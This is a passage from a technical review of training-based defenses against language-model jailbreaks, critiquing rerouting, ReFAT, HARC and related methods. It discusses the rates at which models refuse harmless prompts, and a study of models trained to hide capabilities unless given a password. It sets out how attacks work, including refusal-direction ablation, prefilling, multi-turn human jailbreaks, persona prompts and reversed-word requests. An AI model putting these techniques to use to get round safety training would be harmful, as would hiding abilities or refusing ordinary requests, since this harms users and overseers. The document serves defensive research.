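The similar name might suggest that rerouting descends from Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, which did try to remove a behavior by cutting connections inside a model. They wrote GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as a graph of attention heads and MLPs with 11,611 connections. Each connection e had a weight wₑ between 0 and 1, and the component at its receiving end read

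wₑ × (the real value) + (1 − wₑ) × (a replacement value)

The replacement was either zero or the average value over ordinary text. Training adjusted these weights to make the model worse at predicting toxic comments, while keeping its predictions on ordinary text accurate and cutting as few connections as possible. The method then rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

Cutting 12 connections lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, the score fell from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 connections cut and to 0.441 with 84. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same aim lowered it to 0.008, but made the model much worse at predicting normal text that followed something toxic.

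Zou and colleagues cite this work as an example of removing harmful circuits through mechanistic interpretability, and call such removal insufficient. Their judgment fits the result, since Li, Davies and Nadeau themselves say that their edit does not eliminate toxicity. But the experiment is weak evidence about the whole approach, because it used a small model that had never learned to refuse and tested no jailbreaks. It also did not require anyone to understand a circuit, because the training procedure chose which connections to cut. The citation does show that the designers of rerouting knew of a method based on circuits and chose a different one.

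### The case for a mechanistic origin

One could still argue that rerouting depends on an insight into how jailbreaks work. Zou and colleagues observe that it can be difficult for a model to "reverse-course" once it has begun a harmful answer. Their opening diagram shows refusal training as a barrier at the entrance to a series of harmful internal states, all of which remain accessible to an attacker who gets past it. This account closely resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured, and it explains why rerouting acts on the whole harmful answer instead of only its beginning.

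This observation plays a modest role in the documents. The rerouting paper mentions the difficulty of reversing course when it describes the prefilling attack, as a reason why that attack is strong, but reports no experiment to explain the difficulty. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already described the same tendency in 2023, based on how models behave. Qi and colleagues' paper appeared in the same month as the rerouting paper, and the Haiku study came out the following year. The designers may well have started from a hypothesis about jailbreaks, but anybody could have formed it by watching models answer.

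A better argument starts from the 2023 paper. *Representation Engineering* includes a section on a consistent internal concept of harmfulness, and it found that suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harm. If a jailbroken model still represents harm, it makes sense to build a defense on that representation. The rerouting paper relies on a similar assumption, that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack. But it credits the earlier work for the vectors for controlling a model and the training losses on activations, not for this finding. Its method also pushes the new model's activations on harmful text away from the frozen model's, without using a harmfulness direction.

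The researchers suggest that harmful activations could be rerouted onto a more meaningful target, a refusal direction, but leave this for future work. The training objective would then have used a finding from an analysis of refusal. The published objective uses only the model's own activations on two sets of text, and could have been written without knowing the mechanism of any jailbreak. Rerouting therefore came from representation engineering and unlearning rather than from mechanistic studies of jailbreaks. The researchers present it as an alternative to adversarial training.

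### Stronger tests

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) challenged the strongest robustness claim by repeating the embedding attack on the released models. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the claim because an attacker who can change the input vectors without limit should nearly always succeed, as had happened with other kinds of model. Schwinn also helped develop CAT, the adversarial training method that perturbs embeddings.

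They first improved the attack's optimizer and starting point, which raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 without extra computation. They then sampled up to 20 answers per request over the course of the attack and counted it as successful if any answer was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%.

The intermediate figures are more informative because they show that the original attack was weak, whereas the final step also gives the attacker many more chances. Schwinn and Geisler stress that the vulnerability is not unique to rerouting, since their attack also succeeded every time against three models without it. They consider embedding attacks relevant mainly to open models and unrealistic for proprietary ones, whose users can only type text. The result therefore refutes the claim of robustness to a worst-case attacker but provides little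 evidence about ordinary prompts. The original researchers released their models and helped with the evaluation, but there appears to be no published reply.

A more practical weakness is that people can break the defense over several messages. The original paper had limited its claims to attacks that use a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to talk to defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per attempt and no access to the model's internals. They succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, which had seemed almost invulnerable to automated attacks.

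The testers had less success against the model with rerouting alone than against Cygnet, the opposite of what automated tests had found. Their success rate was also 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined on all three open defenses, including rerouting and targeted latent adversarial training. A successful attack took an average of 13.9 minutes on the rerouted model and 17.3 minutes on the latently trained one. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly, because the people had more turns and more freedom. But about 92% of the successful conversations on these requests needed more than one turn, so the single-turn tests did not cover much of what real users can do.

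Automated suffixes have had much less success. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) rerouted a version of Llama 2 7B with the released code, then attacked it with suffixes from a model trained to generate them in large numbers. The suffixes succeeded on none of the 100 requests in the first test and 10 of 520 in a larger one. The paper suggests that the successful suffixes produced internal states unlike any in the rerouting data. It did not measure those states, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that protection depends on which harms the training text covers.

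*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested whether rerouting removes a capability or only blocks access to it, using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Copying a fixed set of activations into such a model recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After rerouting, the same procedure recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. According to the paper, copying failed because the rerouting adapter acts again on every pass through the model and so disrupts any fixed change made in an earlier layer. The rerouted model still performed almost normally when given the password, and switching off the adapter restored the original lock. In this setting, at least, rerouting made the ability hard to recover with a fixed edit but did not remove it.

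An attacker can also try to avoid triggering the rerouting. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested the released Llama 3 model against an attack that uses constrained decoding. Rerouting was a useful defense when this attack was used alone, but it failed much more often when the attacker also reworded the request. According to the paper, the rewording prevents the harmful representation from forming, so there is nothing to reroute, and the constraints then lead the model into a harmful answer step by step. If this is correct, rerouting can fail when the model doesn't recognize harm, like any training that depends on that recognition.

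## Refusal-feature adversarial training

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is the clearest case of a defense that came from an analysis of jailbreaks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues published both the analysis and the defense in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* in September 2024, three months after the refusal direction paper. They argued that very different attacks all remove the refusal direction from a model's activations, and they trained models to refuse even when that direction is removed.

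### Four attacks and one direction

Yu and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They calculated a refusal direction r at each layer from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, and applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates to 400 HarmBench requests. For each attack, they kept the prompts that jailbroke the model and calculated the average shift s in the residual stream, using the same method as Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors.

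If an attack works by removing the signal for refusal, s should point the opposite way from r. The researchers compared the cosine similarity between s and −r with that between s and a direction computed by splitting the instructions at random. In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks aligned far more closely with −r than with the random direction, except in the earliest layers. The random direction is a weak baseline, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

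The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. The researchers ran the successful jailbreaks again while resetting the component along the refusal direction to its usual level on harmful requests:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + m

Here m is the average component along r̂ when the model processes the same requests without an attack. If m were 4 and a jailbreak had lowered the component to 1.2, setting it back to m would change an activation of (1.2, 5) to (4, 5) and leave the rest of the jailbreak's effect in place. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks.

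Like Ball and colleagues' steering, this shows that restoring the signal is enough to stop the attacks, but not that the attacks worked because the signal was lost. The intervention might also make the model refuse harmless requests. An appendix reports that Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07 with the intervention active, which would hardly be possible if the model were refusing everything. But the appendix's text describes the intervention as restoring the direction, while its table labels it as ablation, so it is unclear which one produced the scores.

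Yu and colleagues conclude that removing the refusal direction is a general mechanism of jailbreaks. Their averages support this as a common tendency, but attacks may not all depend on it equally. *JailbreakLens* found that GCG and PAIR left the main refusal head in Llama 2 fully active.

### Training with the direction removed

ReFAT fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while its refusal direction is missing. At each training step, a random draw decides whether to remove the direction from the activations on harmful requests. The researchers tried several probabilities and settled on one half, so the average loss is

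L = −½ log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log p(refusal | harmful request) − log p(good answer | harmless request)

The loss term computed with the refusal direction removed trains the model to base its refusals on other features. The other two terms preserve its ordinary refusals and its usefulness.

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a direction calculated at the start might soon be out of date. ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests. It removes the direction from about the last three-quarters of the layers, which in Llama 3 means layers 8 to 32. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

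The training data came mostly from the set that Zou and colleagues had assembled for representation rerouting. It contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 XSTest prompts that only sound risky. One pass through the data was enough, and further passes tended to make attacks more successful.

The paper's text describes removing the component along r̂, but its loss formula and pseudocode subtract the whole vector r, so it is unclear which operation was used in training. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (3, 0) and a harmful request had the activation (3.8, 2). Removing the component gives (0, 2), while subtracting r gives (0.8, 2), whose first coordinate is much closer to the harmless average of 1. The difference could matter, because Yu and colleagues found in early tests that setting the component to zero significantly degraded performance, and they noted that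 Llama 3's harmless activations do not center on zero. They therefore reset the component to the harmless average in their analysis, but skipped that step in training because it took time and brought little improvement.

ReFAT clearly meets the test proposed at the start for a defense that came from an analysis, since its training objective contains the refusal direction. The algorithm needs only Arditi and colleagues' account of refusal. The study of the four attacks gave the reason to expect that a model trained this way would also resist jailbreak prompts.

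### The comparison with latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses gradients to search for a harmful perturbation of the activations, whereas ReFAT calculates one from two averages. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judges. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, as percentages, and the number of forward and backward passes each method needs per training step.

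| Training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Direction removed | Passes (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 2,566 / 6 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 11 / 11 |
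| LAT | 3.3 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 / 1 |

The refusal-training control used the same data as ReFAT but never removed the refusal direction. It had almost no effect on GCG or PAIR, so ReFAT's protection against them on Llama 3 must have come from removing that direction. The control did much better against human-written jailbreaks on the other models. It cut their success rate on Mistral from 72.9% to 15.3%, compared with 6.5% for ReFAT, and on Gemma both methods reached 9.9%.

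ReFAT did worse than LAT against GCG but better against PAIR. With 400 requests, chance could plausibly explain the GCG gap, but probably not the PAIR gap. The researchers used the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released and did not retrain it on their own data, so some of the differences may come from the data. ReFAT also left Llama 3 more willing to answer direct harmful requests than either LAT or plain refusal training did.

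ReFAT clearly outperforms other defenses when an attacker removes the refusal direction. This is the least surprising result, because training exposed the model to almost exactly this attack. Robustness to it matters most for open models, whose users can edit activations and weights. In the paper's examples with the direction removed, the ReFAT model starts in the same playful tone as the original model, but then declines. It seems to have learned to refuse after a cooperative opening, although its training data contained no such examples.

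ReFAT's other clear advantage is that it takes less compute. It needs 2.5 passes per step, while LAT needs 22, almost nine times as many. In Llama 3, the extra half pass comes from 64 additional requests every four steps, which average 16 per step, or half of a batch of 32. Yu and colleagues describe R2D2 as needing 1,700 times as much compute as ReFAT, but this ratio fits the forward passes alone. Counting both forward and backward passes gives a factor of about 1,000.

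ReFAT did little damage to general ability. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2 and its MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98, while the LAT model scored 63.8 and 6.54. Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts stayed at about 97%, but the training data included other prompts from the same collection, so this test was probably too easy.

These results suggest that the analysis mainly provided a less compute-intensive replacement for searching for adversarial perturbations, along with robustness to the perturbation used in training. ReFAT's protection against prompt attacks was in the same range as that of LAT and continuous adversarial training, which were designed without an account of how jailbreaks work. The main exception was PAIR, against which ReFAT did better than continuous adversarial training on all three models. The difference was clearest on Mistral, where 21.8% of PAIR attempts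 succeeded with ReFAT and 45.7% with continuous adversarial training.

### How close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues skip the search for a worst-case perturbation because they claim that removing the refusal direction approximates that perturbation. To support this claim, they took each HarmBench request that a model refused and perturbed the residual stream separately with the refusal direction from a given layer and with 99 random vectors, all scaled to length one. After each perturbation, they compared how likely the model was to refuse with how likely it was to comply. (The printed formula for this score appears to be inverted, because it falls as refusal becomes more likely.) When they ranked the 100 vectors by how much they weakened refusal, refusal directions from the last few layers came close to the top.

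A direction can do more damage than 99 random vectors and still be far from the worst one. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The highest of 99 random vectors would usually be about 0.04. If a small perturbation does damage in proportion to its component along the single worst direction w, a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to w would beat all 99 random vectors almost every time, yet do a tenth of the damage that w does. The ranking shows that the refusal direction is much more damaging than a random one, but the worst-case claim requires a comparison with a direction optimized to do harm.

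*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports a similar comparison, between removing the usual difference-in-means direction and removing one found by gradient descent. On the original Llama 3 8B, removing the difference-in-means direction produced harmful answers to 92.0% of requests, and removing the optimized direction produced them for 93.0%. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 60.0% and 44.0%. In models without defensive training, the difference-in-means method therefore seems to find a direction about as harmful to remove as the optimized one.

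That changed once a model had been trained against the direction. Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal, a close successor to ReFAT, on Llama 3. Removing the difference-in-means direction succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the optimized one. A model may learn to refuse without the direction identified by the averages but still depend on another. Recalculating the averages during training, as ReFAT does, wouldn't necessarily reveal the other one.

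An attacker can also remove several directions. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, remove the refusal direction, calculate a new difference in means on the altered model, remove whatever is new in it, and repeat. Trained defenses, including ReFAT, generally withstand a single removal, but under repeated removal even the best trained defense for Llama 3 8B failed 58% of the time in the worst case. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, explain this weakness by arguing that such training leaves harmful and harmless activations easy to separate, so an attacker can estimate a usable direction again from different prompts, another layer or another token. Their defense, INSEP, is meant to make the activations overlap along that direction, and it had the best average score in a comparison with ReFAT and five other defenses on eight models.

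### Failures in other languages and dialects

Yu and colleagues examined GCG prompts that still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama 3. The suffixes often made the model respond in an unusual style of language. In one example, it apologized in Italian and then provided the requested code, and in another it complied in very colloquial English. The researchers suggest that the model was less likely to refuse in these styles because they had calculated the refusal direction from instructions in ordinary English, and they recommend using more varied instructions to calculate it.

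The examples don't establish this cause. The training refusals could equally be the cause if they were mostly in standard English, since the model would have had little practice at refusing in any other style. Results for DeepRefusal give some support to that alternative. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from SORRY-Bench, a set of multilingual prompts. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to between 20% and 29% of them, and the DeepRefusal version to less than 1%, without any training data or directions specific to those languages. But these were plain translated requests, and a suffix that makes the model switch language partway through its response may be harder to resist.

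### Masked features and calibration

A 2025 variant changes which part of the refusal direction the training removes, and adds a correction for excessive refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) call it LATPC and describe it in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They object that ReFAT treats every coordinate of the direction as equally important. Their method pairs harmful with harmless requests, subtracts the activations in each pair, and keeps the 30% of coordinates in which the difference varies least from pair to pair. Training then perturbs the activations on harmful requests by

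x′ = x − λ(m ⊙ d)

where d is the average difference, m is a mask containing a 1 for each coordinate kept and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The strength λ is 0.6.

Suppose three pairs differ by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in one coordinate and by 6, −1 and 4 in another. The average differences are 2 and 3, but only the first coordinate differs consistently. If the mask keeps only that coordinate, training subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from it and leaves the other unchanged. A weakness of this rule is that a coordinate in which harmful and harmless requests never differ would be among the first chosen, because its differences have no variance. Removing its average difference would do nothing, because that average is zero.

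The correction, post-aware calibration, operates while the model runs. At each layer, a linear probe, p = σ(w · x + b), estimates the probability that a request belongs with harmless requests that merely sound harmful. If p is above a low threshold p₀, the method moves x just far enough along w to bring the probability down to p₀:

x′ = x + δw/‖w‖, where δ = (ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − w · x − b) / ‖w‖

For example, if w · x + b is 2, then p is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.01 and a w of length 2, δ is (−4.6 − 2)/2, or −3.3. The model then processes the request as if it looked more ordinary. Yi and colleagues trained the probe only on harmless requests, some of which sound harmful, so it was not trained to exclude truly harmful ones from this change.

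Calibration reduced unnecessary refusals. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from 83.1% to 45.0% for Mistral 7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% for Gemma 7B. Calibration's effect on safety was inconsistent. When Yi and colleagues tested it against an attack that completes a prompt template with tokens found by random search, it raised the attack's success rate on Mistral from 10.7% to 26.4%, as one might expect from a step that makes requests look harmless. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, and Yi and colleagues don't explain why.

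These figures make it hard to attribute LATPC's advantage over ReFAT to the masking. The random-search attack succeeded on 88.1% of HarmBench requests against ReFAT's version of Llama 3 and 13.8% against LATPC's, but most of that gap disappears without calibration. On AdvBench, the two rates were almost the same, at 65% and 63%. LATPC's rate of unnecessary refusals on Llama 3 is also uncertain, because one table in the paper gives 26.2% and another gives 36.2%. ReFAT's rate was 29.2%, so LATPC did either slightly better or clearly worse.

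### Attempts to reproduce the results

Yi and colleagues also ran the fullest separate test of ReFAT against prompt attacks. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, for the original chat models, models given refusal training, and models trained with ReFAT.

| Model | GCG: original | GCG: refusal training | GCG: ReFAT | PAIR: original | PAIR: refusal training | PAIR: ReFAT |
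|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 40.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.5 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 81.1 |

ReFAT again worked well on Llama 3. On Mistral and Qwen2, it did worse than refusal training, which contradicts the original finding for Mistral. ReFAT also lost its advantage over LAT against PAIR, which succeeded only 11.3% of the time against targeted LAT on Llama 3. However, the model trained with targeted LAT refused 44.6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. The ReFAT model refused 29.2%, up from 10.0% for the original model, a much larger side effect than the XSTest results had indicated.

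After ReFAT, even direct harmful requests to Qwen2 succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 13.8% before. The change is so small that weak training seems a more likely cause than a wrong refusal direction. Yi and colleagues were testing ReFAT as a competitor to their own method, so they may have had less reason to tune it.

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. They instead tested DeepRefusal, a stronger relative of ReFAT. Across five models and six prompt attacks, the average attack success rate was low for both defenses, but DeepRefusal (3.25%) did no better than LAT (2.08%).

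Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal calculates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. It also differs in removing that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, including tokens in the answer, and in training the model to recover from harmful openings. Xie and colleagues had tried recalculating the direction during training but found it unstable. The recalculated direction often failed the basic test of causing refusal when added and preventing it when removed. When they removed the model's refusal direction, a version of their method with ReFAT-style recalculation gave harmful answers 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the version with a fixed direction.

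This contradicts Yu and colleagues' results so sharply that something else may have gone wrong in the experiment. Prefilling succeeded 76.2% of the time against the recalculating version, but only 3.0% against a model that had recovery training and no removal. Recalculation alone shouldn't undo recovery training so completely. The experiment also tested one part of ReFAT inside a different procedure, so it is not a replication.

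Even robustness to removal may not require training on the refusal direction. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama 3, removing the difference-in-means direction never succeeded against a model trained with continuous adversarial training, which perturbs only the embeddings. That model complied with 85% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 18% of XSTest's, which are harmless but sound harmful, so its resistance may come partly from refusing too readily. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests a simpler remedy, which is to vary how the refusals in the training data begin. In its case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, repetitive openings were associated with a fragile refusal direction, and more varied openings made refusal harder to remove.

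## Training defenses built on newer accounts of refusal

ReFAT trains a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction. Several later defenses start from evidence that this direction is only part of how models refuse. It is hard to tell how much this evidence contributed to a defense's success, because fine-tuning a model on thousands of refusals makes it safer by itself. The most useful experiments therefore keep the training data the same and remove only the part of the method based on that evidence.

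### Four directions and three attacks

*HARC* extends the distinction between harmfulness and refusal from the prompt to the answer. Its researchers calculated the two prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, using the token positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and calculated two more:

harmfulness in the answer = mean over harmful answers − mean over harmless answers

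refusal in the answer = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

Harmfulness and refusal each have one direction in the prompt and another in the answer. The harmful answers came from a model that normally refuses, after its refusal direction was ablated. At layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, the four directions overlap considerably. At layer 27, the harmfulness and refusal directions are much closer to right angles, while each concept's direction in the prompt stays aligned with its direction in the answer.

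The researchers measured successful prompts from three attacks along these directions. DAN, a persona that supposedly has no rules, lowered refusal but left harmfulness high. PAIR lowered harmfulness below the level of harmless prompts but left refusal active. CodeAttack, which hides a request in a code-completion task, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The harmfulness signal often returned once the model began to answer. DAN and PAIR answers scored about as high as other harmful answers, and CodeAttack answers scored moderately. The researchers plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the results show that the signal appeared but not whether it lasted. The refusal direction was also active in the DAN and PAIR answers, even though the model complied. The researchers think it became active too late to change the answer.

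The PAIR result is the least certain. Probes in *JailbreakLens* classified PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers of Llama 2, and Coalson and Hong found that PAIR reduces the activity of the refusal direction. *HARC* reports negative harmfulness values for PAIR in nearly all layers, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement over harmfulness. *HARC* also describes Qwen2.5 7B inconsistently. One description places PAIR prompts at moderate to high levels on both directions, and another reports negative harmfulness in both models.

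### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

If at least one of the signals usually survives an attack, training the model to activate both together should make it refuse. *HARC* measures each signal as a cosine similarity, p, between the model's activation and the relevant direction. The losses at the prompt are

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

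with the margin m set to 0.5. A harmful request with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which falls to zero when both reach 0.5. The same losses apply to the averaged answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless conversations close to the original's.

The method acts on up to four layers, chosen where the four directions are most distinct, and updates the directions every 200 steps. Each term in the formula can be reduced separately, so the formula itself does not couple the two signals. The researchers acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly over many updates. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much better aligned in the chosen layers.

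The attack success rates in the paper are average grades. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. If every answer earned a 2, the grade for a warning or impartial generalities, the reported rate would be 0.25 even though no attack had succeeded.

HARC reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average score over four attacks from 0.430 to 0.092, compared with 0.120 for representation rerouting and 0.067 for preference optimization. The HARC model refused 3.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 10.9% for the original model and 48.8% for the model trained with preference optimization. On Qwen2.5 7B, HARC reduced the score from 0.632 to 0.133, while rerouting reduced it only to 0.509. The researchers had trouble getting rerouting to work on Qwen even with longer training, so that comparison may understate how well rerouting can perform. General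 ability hardly changed in either HARC model.

The table shows the experiment that separates the effect of the coupling losses from that of ordinary safety training. Scores are averages over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack, and refusals are percentages of harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack score | Llama 3.1 8B: refusals | Qwen2.5 7B: attack score | Qwen2.5 7B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
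| None | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Refusal training | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| Refusal training, predictions kept close | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
| The same, with coupling at the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9 | 0.147 | 5.7 |
| The same, with coupling in the answer | 0.113 | 7.8 | 0.217 | 10.4 |
| The same, with coupling at both | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

Adding the coupling losses at both positions roughly halved the attack score on both models, so extra refusal training can't explain the whole improvement. This is good evidence that the losses help, but weaker evidence for the account of refusal behind them, because there was no control with random directions or with another loss that separates harmful activations from harmless ones.

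The full method adds losses during the answer because harmfulness was found to return there, but those losses gave no clear extra protection. On Qwen, coupling at the prompt alone lowered PAIR's score to 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the full method. If PAIR works by hiding harm in the prompt, training only at the prompt should have been the weaker defense. The main benefit of training at both positions was fewer unnecessary refusals.

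CodeAttack remained the hardest attack, with scores of 0.29 on Llama and 0.34 on Qwen. The researchers say that its activations are almost at right angles to both directions and therefore produce almost no gradient. But if θ is the angle between an activation h and a direction, the gradient of their cosine similarity has length

sin θ / ‖h‖

For a given length of h, this is greatest at right angles. A likelier reason is that the training requests were mostly plain, so the model never learned to recognise harmful requests written as code.

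The method also worked on much larger models than most defenses of this kind have been tested on. The average score over the four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5 72B, though CodeAttack still scored 0.438 on the Qwen model.

These tests used fixed prompts from each attack's published collection, so even PAIR could not revise its prompts to suit the defense. The researchers tried no adaptive attack and left out GCG. They did test an attacker who can change the weights. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC's protection in Llama 3.1 8B, while undoing rerouting's took about 400. The researchers attribute this difference to the small part of the activations that HARC changes. They give the same reason for its small effect on general ability.

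### Making refusal redundant

Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-open" from engineering, where it describes a safety system that lets things through when a part breaks. Earlier work had found several refusal directions in the same model, but Coalson and Hong found that removing one was still enough to disable refusal in the four models they checked. They wanted refusal to fail closed, so that it would survive the loss of any one direction.

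Their training runs for ten rounds. In each, a gradient search finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model and adds it to those found earlier. The method then removes the whole space that these directions span:

x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space as the directions found so far. Suppose those directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2, and a harmful request has the activation (3, 2, 4). Removing only the newer direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 4), which still has a component of 0.5 along the older one. Removing the whole span gives (0, 0, 4), and the model must learn to refuse using what is left.

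The model trains on 5,000 harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model generated, while the span is removed at every layer and token. The span stays in place for harmless requests, which include 200 prompts from XSTest, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions on them close to the original model's.

Training produced several directions that can each cause refusal. In Llama 3 8B, adding any one of five directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions together, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, the rate rose to 97%.

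Coalson and Hong also measured how far jailbreaks suppress the directions. In the trained Llama 3 8B, the first five directions had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with activations on harmful requests and at most 0.03 with activations on harmless ones. GCG lowered all five similarities by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53 to 58%, close to the harmless level, but the other three by only 25 to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active and can enforce refusal.

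The removal experiment complicates this conclusion, because the model still refuses 99% of plain harmful requests without any of the ten directions and so must have another way to refuse. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds create nonlinear mechanisms that their search can't capture. The directions that stay active under attack may help stop jailbreaks, but these results don't show that they are responsible. Redundancy also has limits, since a fresh gradient search on the trained Llama 3 8B found a single direction whose removal made 17.0% of harmful requests succeed, though this is less than half the rate for DeepRefusal.

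Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.5% for continuous adversarial training and 11.1% for recovery training. LAT's rate was 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trained models had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, complying with 88.5% on average, compared with 70.5 to 77.8% for the other defenses. Llama 3 8B complied with 92% of XSTest prompts, compared with 60% under LAT and 70% under DeepRefusal. However, the test included only 50 XSTest prompts, and training had used others from the same collection.

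In an ablation on Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often when the procedure removed only the newest direction instead of all the directions together. That weaker version probably still cut the success rate from 54.8% to below 10%, so most of the reduction did not depend on redundancy. Coalson and Hong do not report a version with the same data and ten rounds but no removal, which would show how much of the reduction came from extra safety training. Replacing their gradient search with the simpler difference in means gave similar protection but lowered general accuracy by 5.1%.

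An attack on a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B provides better evidence that depending on one direction for refusal can be dangerous. FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it, succeeded 82% of the time and suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

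The attacks were more demanding than those in *HARC*, because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searched for new prompts against each defended model. None of the attacks was designed to suppress many refusal directions at once. Coalson and Hong also tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request. At least one variation succeeded for 14% of requests on the defended Llama 2 7B and 12% on the defended Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% on the original models. The models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

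The trained Llama 3 8B resisted the six prompt attacks best but was much more vulnerable to prefilling. When an attacker supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of its answer, it gave harmful answers 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. Its training refusals all started from the first word, so it was never trained to switch to refusing partway through an answer. That can't be the full explanation, because the Gemma and Qwen models were trained on the same kind of refusals and failed at most 5.5% of the time. Redundant directions can evidently protect the decision at the start of an answer without protecting what follows.

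### When a reasoning model stops refusing

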